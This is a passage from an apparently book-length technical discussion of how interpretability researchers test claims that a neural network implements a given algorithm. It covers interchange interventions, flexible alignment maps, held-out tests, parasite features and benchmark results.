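Explanations that name an algorithm also need to be compared with rival algorithms that solve the same task. For the equality network, Geiger and colleagues tried one that stores only the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step. It scored about 0.5 in every layer. Another, which stores only the first equality, scored 0.99 in a 32-unit network, the same as the full algorithm. This is consistent with the full algorithm, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the first. But the 0.99 for the first equality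 alone is not evidence that the network computes the second.

When a program searches for the alignment, the search needs a control. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The search couldn't raise the IIA at all in small networks, but the IIA began to climb once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A larger network gives the search more random structure to exploit, so a trained network's high IIA is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

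## Proofs and small experiments on perfect scores

An explanation with an IIA of 100% correctly predicts the network's output on every interchange in the test. If a rival explanation also scores 100%, we can't tell from the score which of the two describes the network. In a very small network, researchers can find out how often this happens by testing every candidate explanation.

### Every explanation of a nine-unit network

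In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and searched for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and one output.

One search started with circuits. The researchers removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the unit's activations. The circuits had about 536 valid labellings each on average, so the network had more than 45,000 explanations of this kind.

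Many of these explanations differ only in their predictions for interventions that nobody ran. For a second XOR network, the researchers list all 24 labellings of one circuit. The first two differ only at the output unit, which receives signals from two units, P and Q. In one labelling the output unit computes "not P", and in the other it computes "Q and not P". These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, and no input to the network produces that state. An experimenter could set both units to 0 to see which label is right, but the search only checked labels against states that occur in ordinary runs.

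The other search started with algorithms and did use interventions. There are 56 ways to write XOR as a formula up to three steps deep, ignoring the order of terms. For each formula they tested, the researchers looked for ways to assign its intermediate steps to groups of units that gave an IIA of 100%. In the main example, they tested only two formulas and found 159 such assignments in total. In the second network, they tested all 56 formulas and found 12 such assignments, spread across four formulas.

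IIA therefore rejected 52 of the 56 formulas. The remaining four amount to only two distinct algorithms, because they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair store the same two facts with 0 and 1 swapped. In one pair, the first formula computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires each to be true. The second computes "neither" and "both" and requires each to be false. No interchange can tell the two apart. One of the two distinct algorithms works out the whole answer and then adds a redundant check.

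A perfect score can still leave unclear where in the network a step happens. In the simplest formula, either of two units can stand for "A or B" with a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues count the two assignments as incompatible explanations because they place the same step in different parts of the network. But the network may store the value of "A or B" in both units, in which case both assignments are correct but incomplete.

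Holding out some of the interchanges would not have helped here. As with the AND network, there are only 16 per variable, and IIA already averages over all of them. Separating the survivors would require a different test, such as changing two variables at once. The IIA in this study changes one variable at a time, and a later section covers what such tests miss.

The pattern held across many networks. In small networks trained on a single logical function, an average of 2.7 algorithms per network passed the IIA test, with about ten assignments in total. The circuit search found an average of 52 circuits and 107,000 labellings per network. When the researchers varied the size of the hidden layers, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

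The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network has fewer idle units. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

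Méloux and colleagues question choosing the smallest circuit, because they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They also point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control the network. This is reasonable when the explanations agree on every intervention we might make. It is harder to accept for the "not P" and "Q and not P" labels, because at least one of them gives a wrong prediction.

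Some interventions can separate circuits that otherwise match a network equally well. In another toy network, two circuits matched the full network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. When the units they shared with the network were set to values from the normal range, one circuit followed the network's output slightly more closely. Extreme values mostly failed to separate the circuits, probably because units of this type level off at high activations. Changing units outside the circuits did not separate them either. Normal values caused no problem for either circuit, and with extreme values every circuit tested failed.

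### A theorem about flexible alignment maps

Philosophers raised a more general version of this problem decades ago. On a simple view of computation, a physical system runs a program if we can label its states so that they follow the same order as the program's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this view makes the claim that a system runs a program trivial. A rock goes through many slightly different states in a minute, and we can label those states with the successive steps of any program.

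*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's reply to these triviality arguments. Chalmers required that separate parts of the program correspond to separate parts of the system, and that the system's parts affect one another as the program specifies. An arbitrarily labelled rock doesn't meet these conditions. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, and interchange interventions test them, so we might expect this kind of argument not to apply to IIA.

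It isn't, if the alignment map can take any form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinitely long. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
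3. In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that produces each possible output, without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The map must also be reversible, because an experimenter has to translate the activations into new coordinates, swap one of these, and translate back.

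The AND network from the last section shows how the proof works. It has four possible inputs, so we can give each a serial number: (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. The map turns the two hidden activations into two copies of the input's serial number, so the activations for (0, 1) become 2–2 and those for (1, 0) become 3–3. The first coordinate stands for V₁, which stores the first input, and the second stands for V₂. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of its variable.

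Next we interchange V₁, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The first coordinate becomes 3 and the second stays 2. No input produces this combination, so we can translate it back into any activations that aren't already in use. The algorithm returns "true" for this interchange, so we choose activations that make the network return "true", such as 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2 and exceed the threshold of 1. When the experimenter swapped the actual hidden unit, the network returned "false".

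Treating all 12 such mixed combinations this way raises the IIA from 81.25% to 100%, although the network has not changed. The map works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and matching a different algorithm only requires different entries.

The general proof builds such a table layer by layer. Because the inputs form a list, the activations that can occur also form a list, even after interchanges in earlier layers. The space of all possible activations is far larger than any list, so there are always enough serial numbers and unused activations. The second assumption lets a serial number identify the input, and the third guarantees that some activations give the desired output. A small change to those activations leaves the output the same, so a whole region of activations gives that output, and each combination can have its own activations. The spare unit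 passes information about earlier variables to the next layer, and the fifth assumption makes the network's answers right when nobody intervenes.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm with the right outputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network for adding numbers matches an algorithm for sorting them. But if we allow every possible map, a perfect IIA isn't evidence for one way of adding numbers over another.

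The map has the same defect as the altered version of Galileo's law. It gives the right result for the activations that interchanges produce, but the proof doesn't guarantee the right result for nearby activations, which Hitchcock and Woodward would require. Two nearly identical sets of activations can have completely different coordinates. The theorem also doesn't cover other kinds of intervention, such as doubling an activation.

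The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to produce some words, but this seems to be rare in practice.

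A bigger limitation is that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. Building the lookup table requires complete knowledge of the network and of every possible input. Researchers have to learn the map from a sample, and the maps they can learn this way might be much less of a problem.

### Maps learned from data

Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The identity map assigns variables directly to units. A linear map first rotates the activations, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks, which become more flexible with more layers or units.

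They began with the equality task from the last section, training each map on 1.28 million interchanges and testing it on 10,000 others. The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps gave high scores in the first layers but much lower ones in the third, as in the earlier work, which might suggest that the network computes the two equalities early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer.

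The non-linear maps also did well on small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps caught up.

The algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object failed with every map, and its IIA stayed at around 50%. Since the theorem might lead us to expect a perfect score, the researchers checked how well the map fitted its training data. It got more than 99% of the interchanges right when trained on 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. Apparently, the map could memorise the small set but not the large one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use IIA, since it shows that a map of limited size can fail when given enough data to fit.

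The results for language models were more worrying. The researchers used a version of the indirect-object task and models from the open Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave to B") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave to A"). It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

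Only the two larger models learned this task in training. But a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% for every model size before training, when none of the models could do the task. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before. For the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map had a nearly perfect score at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

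The untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain these scores. The map probably learned to do the task itself. An untrained model's activations still contain information about which names appeared and in what order. A flexible map can use this information to choose activations that make the rest of the model output the right name. Sutter and colleagues noticed that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

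The most direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Given three pairs of objects, the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm checks, for each outer pair, whether it and the middle pair both match, and then whether this holds for either outer pair. The other first checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and then whether the middle pair does too. The researchers trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, using the interchange-based training method from the last section.

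With a linear map, the correct algorithm scored 100% in the layer where the researchers had put it. The wrong algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With a non-linear map, the difference almost vanished in the first network, and both algorithms scored 100% in the second. The networks and pairs of algorithms were the same, so the choice of map alone determined whether IIA could distinguish the correct algorithm from the wrong one.

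We can't just require linear maps, because a network may store some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers, where the size of each activation pattern encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. If we allowed only linear maps, we would wrongly reject a correct explanation of these recurrent networks, but with sufficiently flexible maps we would accept wrong explanations of any network. The title of Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to this dilemma. Linear maps can also find spurious features, which the next section covers.

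An earlier debate concerned probes, which are small models that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that is there, while a complex one may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers proposed various ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. The Pythia experiments suggest comparing accuracy and complexity for alignment maps too. As the largest model learned the task, the map needed fewer and fewer layers for a perfect score, so the complexity of the simplest map that succeeds is more informative than the score of the most flexible one.

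### What happened with new names

All the scores so far come from test data of the same form as the training data. In the indirect-object experiments, the training and test sets used the same names but shared no sentences. A map could therefore learn something about each name during training and use it in the test.

Sutter and colleagues report in an appendix what happened when the test sentences contained only new names. They used the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and intervened in a middle layer:

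| Model | Map | Same names in training and test | New names in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Trained | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | Linear | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |

In their main discussion, the researchers say only that the map failed to generalise to new names. The appendix shows that this happened with the untrained model, and that the non-linear map still had a perfect score with the trained model.

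This is the easiest kind of held-out test, with the same type of intervention applied to new inputs, but it was enough to separate a model that can do the task from one that can't. The untrained model's 100% score depended on names in the map's training data. For the trained model, the map must have relied on something that works for names in general, probably the model's own way of handling names.

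This result comes from one model size and one task, so some other map might still pass the test on an untrained model. A larger map trained on more names, for example, might learn a general rule for picking the right name. The researchers also didn't test a rival algorithm on the new names. Testing on new names can therefore rule out a map that fits an untrained network, but we don't know whether it can identify the right algorithm in a trained one. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with the three pairs of objects, where the right answer is known, and using test inputs that differ more from the training inputs.

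### Does generalisation answer the theorem?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a set of permitted maps, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if any map at all makes the two match. But they don't think this makes the algorithm a good explanation of the network, because a good explanation has to help us predict what the network will do in new situations. This requirement limits which maps are useful.

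They illustrate the difference with a small circuit for the equality task that stores two bits. One bit records whether the first pair of objects matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. The other holds the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step and copies to the output. It seems wrong to say that this circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

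But a suitable map makes it match that algorithm exactly. Under this map, the first bit stands for "the first pair matches", and "the second pair matches" is true when the two bits are equal. These translations are correct on every input. When both pairs match, both bits are 1. To change the first variable to "different" while leaving the second at "same", an experimenter must set the first bit to 0 and then also set the second to 0 to keep the two equal. The output changes to "false", as the algorithm predicts, because the map requires flipping the second bit, which holds the answer.

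Geiger and colleagues would say that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm, but that the algorithm may not explain its behaviour well. The map is as good as any other for controlling this one circuit on these inputs, because it specifies exactly which bits to change. They argue that we almost always want more than that kind of control, because we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks we care about rarely have a fixed list of inputs.

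Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". This prediction assumes that the child's mind treats new objects in the same way as old ones. We have no reason to expect that if the algorithm matches the child's mind only through a strange map. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps that pick out the parts the system itself uses.

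This is a good account of why the theorem's maps seem useless as explanations, but requiring generalisation doesn't by itself exclude them. The map in the proof is right for every possible input, so the complete lookup table would pass any test with new names. The requirement only helps when the map has to be found from a limited sample. A table built from sentences about Mary and John has no entries for Alice and Tom, so anyone using it would have to guess.

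A held-out test therefore tests the map together with the procedure that produced it. This is enough for most practical purposes, since nobody will ever have the complete table. But the result depends on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones. For example, the non-linear maps for the untrained Pythia models scored perfectly on new sentences and failed only when the names were new as well.

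Geiger and colleagues also understate the problem by saying that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but such networks learned nearly perfect maps for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the indirect-object task, including some for models that could not do the task.

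The theorem covers only interchanges, so other kinds of intervention would be a harder test for a lookup table than new inputs are. Requiring the map to work near the actual activations would rule out tables whose entries change abruptly from one point to the next. It might not rule out the learned maps, which are smooth and still gave high scores on untrained networks.

The choice of permitted maps therefore remains open. Geiger and colleagues think there is a case for linear maps, because other parts of a network can easily use linearly encoded information. But they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and they don't give a rule for finding it.

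## Tests on new inputs with the same kind of intervention

Most researchers who look for algorithms in trained language models allow only rotations or similar linear maps, then test the alignment on new prompts with the same type of intervention. This test detects maps that have memorised their training data, but some spurious alignments pass it easily.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied such tests to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is obsolete, so the design of the tests matters more than the findings about the model.

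The task is to judge whether a price lies within a range. A prompt might tell Alpaca to answer yes only if an item costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then give a price of 3.50. Alpaca answers 85% of such prompts correctly, as long as the range is between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly and searched the network for each of them:

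| Algorithm | What it stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | The same, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Range | The two limits themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Interchanges can distinguish these algorithms even though ordinary prompts can't. For example, the base can be the prompt above, and the source can have a price of 2.00 and a range of 2.50 to 7.50. If the network stores whether the price is above the lower limit, the interchange copies "false" into the base, and the answer changes from yes to no. If the network stores the range, the interchange copies 2.50 to 7.50, which contains the base's price of 3.50, so the answer stays yes.

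Comparing the scores with those from random rotations makes the result clearer. Learning the rotation adds 0.36 to 0.40 for the two algorithms that compare the price with a limit, but only 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. The lower-limit algorithm scores higher than the one with both limits, although it describes less of the computation. As with causal scrubbing, an explanation that describes less can fail in fewer ways.

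The researchers then kept the learned rotations fixed and changed the prompts. They trained one rotation for the lower-limit algorithm using only the range 5.49 to 8.49, and tested it on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. For the algorithm with both limits, they added irrelevant text before the instruction, using 20 passages written by GPT-4. The IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83. It was also 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

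Changing the answer words lowered the IIA in the last few layers at the end of the prompt. This makes sense if Alpaca first computes whether the price is within the limits and then selects a word.

All four algorithms always give the right answer, so none of them can explain Alpaca's mistakes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for both limits fell to 0.71. A later section covers explanations that predict errors.

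The most useful control was a LLaMA network with random weights, which can't do the task. Searching its first layer still produced alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% that always guessing the more common answer would get. The researchers could also find directions in this network that made it output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the alignments scored 0% on all the changed prompts and on a second random network.

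New inputs exposed these accidental alignments, as new names did in the untrained Pythia model. The Alpaca tests are less useful for choosing between algorithms, because the researchers report transfer results only for the two that had already done well. The range algorithm's 0.72 might also have transferred to new prompts.

### A shared benchmark

Most groups, including the Alpaca researchers, choose their own prompts, source inputs and layers, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, gives everyone the same test. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit either circuits of specified sizes or an importance score for each connection, and the benchmark uses the scores to build the circuits. In the causal variable track, they submit an alignment map, its inverse, and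 a list of the coordinates that hold the variable.

The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The causal variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

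Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement activations. Researchers therefore can't raise a score by choosing easier counterfactual inputs, and the private test set stops them from tuning a method to the test questions. But fixing the counterfactual inputs also fixes the distribution of interventions, so a high score gives little information about performance on other distributions.

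*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private-test results for the original methods and ten new ones from four teams. One measure in the circuit track is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so lower scores are better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75, the best original method 0.03, and the best new ones 0.02, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On the harder science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

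The leading methods use attribution patching, which uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of running every patch separately. One new entry repeats this on different samples of the training data and discards connections that help in some samples and hurt in others, so in effect it tests each connection on new inputs during the search. It did very well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching. Another entry scored 0.02 on identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5.

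These scores depend on finding the circuit with the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses to test it. Plain attribution patching scores 0.03 when researchers find the GPT-2 circuit by replacing activations with counterfactual values, but 0.29 when they use averages.

The causal variable track uses IIA. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

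| Method | Continent of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Choose single units | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Learned rotation | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Rotation trained with a simple non-linear step | 84 (89) | 53 (65) | – |
| Rotation trained with an added small network | 83 (89) | – | 81 (94) |

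Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features without targeting a particular variable. They were a popular method, but on these tests they do worse than selecting from the network's own units. Learned rotations, which are guided by the proposed algorithm, do better than both.

Swapping a whole activation, the method in the first row of the table, can score very well at the right layer even though it doesn't identify where in the activation the variable is. For the position of the right answer in Qwen 2.5, it reaches 99% at its best layer, compared with 100% for a learned rotation. The two methods differ much more in their averages over layers, which are 49% and 78%. Small differences on the multiple-choice task also call for caution, because its private test set has only 50 questions. With 50 independent results, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.19.

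The methods in the last two rows of the table improve on plain rotations by 8 or 9 points for continents, 9 for languages and 12 for countries. Arad and colleagues don't take these gains as proof of better explanations, since a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They cite the theorem on unrestricted maps and ask for more controls. The simpler of the two methods does as well as the more flexible one on cities, so the extra flexibility probably isn't the reason for the gain there. Neither result includes a control on an untrained network.

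### Explaining only some of the inputs

Many of the scores in the table lie between 50% and 80%, and these are hard to interpret. An explanation with an IIA of 70% might be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or it might be a misleading description of the whole computation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) address this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by letting an explanation cover only the inputs it fits.

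They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each candidate algorithm describes a stage in turning the three numbers into one total. With 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 5 + 1 as the source, the interchange should give 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 if a layer stores the first number by itself. It should give 8 + 8 = 16 if the layer stores the sum of the first two numbers, and 4 + 6 = 10 if the layer stores the sum of the last two.

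Up to layer 4, the interchange results fit an algorithm that stores the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total is left. In between, every nontrivial algorithm is partly right. Storing the sum of the first two numbers fits better than storing the other sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. The algorithm that stores only the total has a perfect score in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify the steps that lead to the answer.

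For the layers in between, Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different algorithms:

1. For each algorithm, they use the alignment they have already learned and run the interchanges between all pairs of inputs.
2. They rank the inputs by how well their interchanges worked.
3. They add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the IIA within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
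4. They keep the largest group that any algorithm produces, remove its inputs, and repeat the process with the rest.

Any remaining inputs go to the trivial algorithm. The share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms is the coverage, which the researchers call the strength of the hypothesis. Raising the threshold makes the explanation more accurate but lowers its coverage.

Combining algorithms improves this trade-off. The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It could evaluate the part in brackets first, or convert the expression to "X or not Y" and evaluate that. At a threshold of 100%, the individual algorithms in two of the comparisons covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while combinations covered 75% in one and 88% in the other. At a threshold of 80%, each algorithm could cover all the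 inputs by itself, so combining them did not increase coverage.

These figures measure fit, because the researchers choose the groups using the same interchanges that they then score. In their own small illustration, an algorithm has an IIA of 29% over all pairs of eight inputs. The procedure picks five of the eight, and the IIA rises to 45%, although the only change is which inputs the explanation covers.

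The threshold also applies only to interchanges between two inputs in the same group. Suppose two groups of 28 inputs cover 56 of the 64 logical expressions, or 88%. Only 756 of the 2,016 possible pairs have both inputs in the same group, so a perfect score would leave the other 62% untested.

A fair test on new inputs would need a rule, set in advance, for which algorithm applies to which input. Pîslar and colleagues give an example in which the network adds in a different order depending on the size of the first number. But their procedure produces only a list of inputs, which can't be used to predict what happens on an input that isn't on it. The groups may also be scattered, the defect Hitchcock and Woodward found in the altered version of Galileo's law. Still, reporting coverage next to accuracy is better than reporting an IIA of 70% alone, because it shows whether the successes are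 concentrated in some of the inputs.

### Parasite features

An alignment can also do well on new inputs by joining two real but unrelated features of the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction in a layer that separates the inputs into two groups, and another that steers the output. The alignment joins them so that swapping the first appears to control the second.

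The main example is an absurd grammar rule that no competent language model follows. The rule makes the verb singular or plural depending on the gender of the noun, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

Suppose a layer stores gender and grammatical number as two coordinates. Gender is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, so it is −1 for both nouns. Later layers output "are" if number is above 0, and ignore gender when they choose the verb.

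We can also describe the same layer with two different coordinates, gender and gender minus number. This map is linear and reversible. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, 2). An interchange copies the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (1, 0). Gender is now 1 and gender minus number is still 0, so number must also be 1, and the network outputs "are".

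Gender now seems to control the verb, but only because the map changes number whenever it changes gender. The new state is the one the network would have for "women", so a check for artificial activations would not flag it.

A plain rotation is less suited to this. If we rotate the original coordinates by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that mixes gender and number equally, "man" moves to (0, 0), exactly on the threshold. Rotations can't stretch distances, so they produce a complete parasite only if the signal along the separating direction is strong enough. Other linear maps can amplify a weak signal.

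Sutter and colleagues prove a general result for linear maps. Let the two groups of inputs lie more than δ on either side of a midpoint, and let s be the largest difference within a group. Suppose the map turns a difference of d between two inputs into a shift of kd along the steering direction. An interchange between the groups has to change the output from any starting point. This is certain if 2δk > m + t, where t is the threshold for changing the output and m is the largest value that occurs along the steering direction on ordinary inputs. An interchange within a group has to leave the output alone. This is certain if sk < g, where g is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold. A suitable k exists if

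g / s > (m + t) / 2δ

The groups must be compact and far apart compared with the distances along the steering direction. This condition can hold even if the network does not use the separating direction to choose its output.

### Parasites in trained models

The researchers searched for the gender rule in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their map rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. The intervention strongly affected the verb in the new sentences, while plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

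Plain rotations are not safe either. In GPT-2 medium, which is smaller than this Pythia model, they did as well as the more flexible map. At the best layer, the interchange multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 13. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, the largest factors were about 8 for a rotation and 17 for the more flexible map.

The gender rule is easy to reject because it gives the wrong verb on ordinary sentences about women. A parasite can mislead people when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues argue that this happens with the carry in two-digit addition, one of the variables in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so the algorithm carries a one. In 18 + 11 = 29, the units add up to 9, so the carry is zero. Copying that zero into the first sum should change its answer from 91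 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but a learned rotation reaches an IIA of only 65% for the carry at its best layer (see the table above). The slightly more flexible map worked much better on 1,000 held-out sums. A researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that the network has a carry variable and that the earlier search used too simple a map.

Three further tests suggest otherwise. The researchers moved prompts to many points in the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed at each one. Prompts with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real noun-verb agreement in Pythia, the two directions lined up, and singular and plural nouns each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

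Sutter and colleagues also removed the two coordinates. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than those from random removals, but it is only about three more errors per thousand sums. If these coordinates held the only record of the carry, removing them should cause errors in many of the sums that need a carry. As they acknowledge, backup components could compensate for some of the loss, as happened with the Name Movers.

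In my view of the evidence the third test would be the most persuasive.

The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, which no method of addition would do. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. Because the map can make the carry appear to control almost any change in the answer, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that the network adds this way.

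Testing on new words also fails to detect a parasite. In another experiment, Llama read short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether they were positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic, entertainment or food, control the judgement, then tested it on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swapping the topic still made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

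A parasite uses directions that the trained network itself applies to new words, so it generalises as well as those directions do. The map for the untrained Pythia model, by contrast, failed on new names. Controls on random networks can't rule out a parasite, because a random network hasn't learned the directions it uses.

The Alpaca result is somewhat less open to this objection, because the alignment also worked when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". An alignment that only steered the model towards particular words would probably have failed this test, but one that steered it towards agreement in general could have passed.

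### The earlier dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues explain, it involves two directions. The first separates the inputs but doesn't affect later layers, so it has no effect on the output. The second can change the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction halfway between the two carries the difference from the first into the second and changes the output. Makelov and colleagues considered this unfaithful to the network because it relies on the null space, the set of directions that don't affect later layers.

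Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space isn't a fault in itself. If a layer stores a variable along one direction and later layers read it along a slightly different one, part of the stored direction lies in the null space even though the network uses the variable. A test that rejected every direction lying partly in the null space would also reject correct explanations.

This objection does not apply to parasite features, because neither direction has to lie in the null space. The network may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses number to choose the verb. The mistake is joining two directions that the network keeps separate. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case.

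Their argument depends on being able to tell when two directions are causally unrelated, which they define only informally. They say it is enough that the features are unrelated in the data, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other steers the output. Gender and verb number are obviously unrelated in the data. But a carry should change the tens digit, so the case against the carry variable has to depend on the geometry, the removal test and the other amounts. Even if the variable they found is a parasite, Llama may still compute a carry and store it in a non-linear form that these maps can't find.

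## Tests with a different kind of intervention

Sutter and colleagues doubted the carry variable in Llama partly because removing its coordinates caused almost no errors, even though swapping them had changed the answers. Researchers can test a circuit in a similar way, using a type of intervention that they did not use to find or choose it.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller and colleagues retested published circuits with slightly different methods and showed how much the choice of a family of interventions can matter. The indirect-object circuit reaches 87% of the full network's logit difference when experimenters replace whole attention heads outside it. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, so Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside it instead, and the average rose to almost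 150%. Another circuit, which names an athlete's sport, worked when averages replaced the signals outside it, but its score fell to zero when signals from other prompts replaced them.

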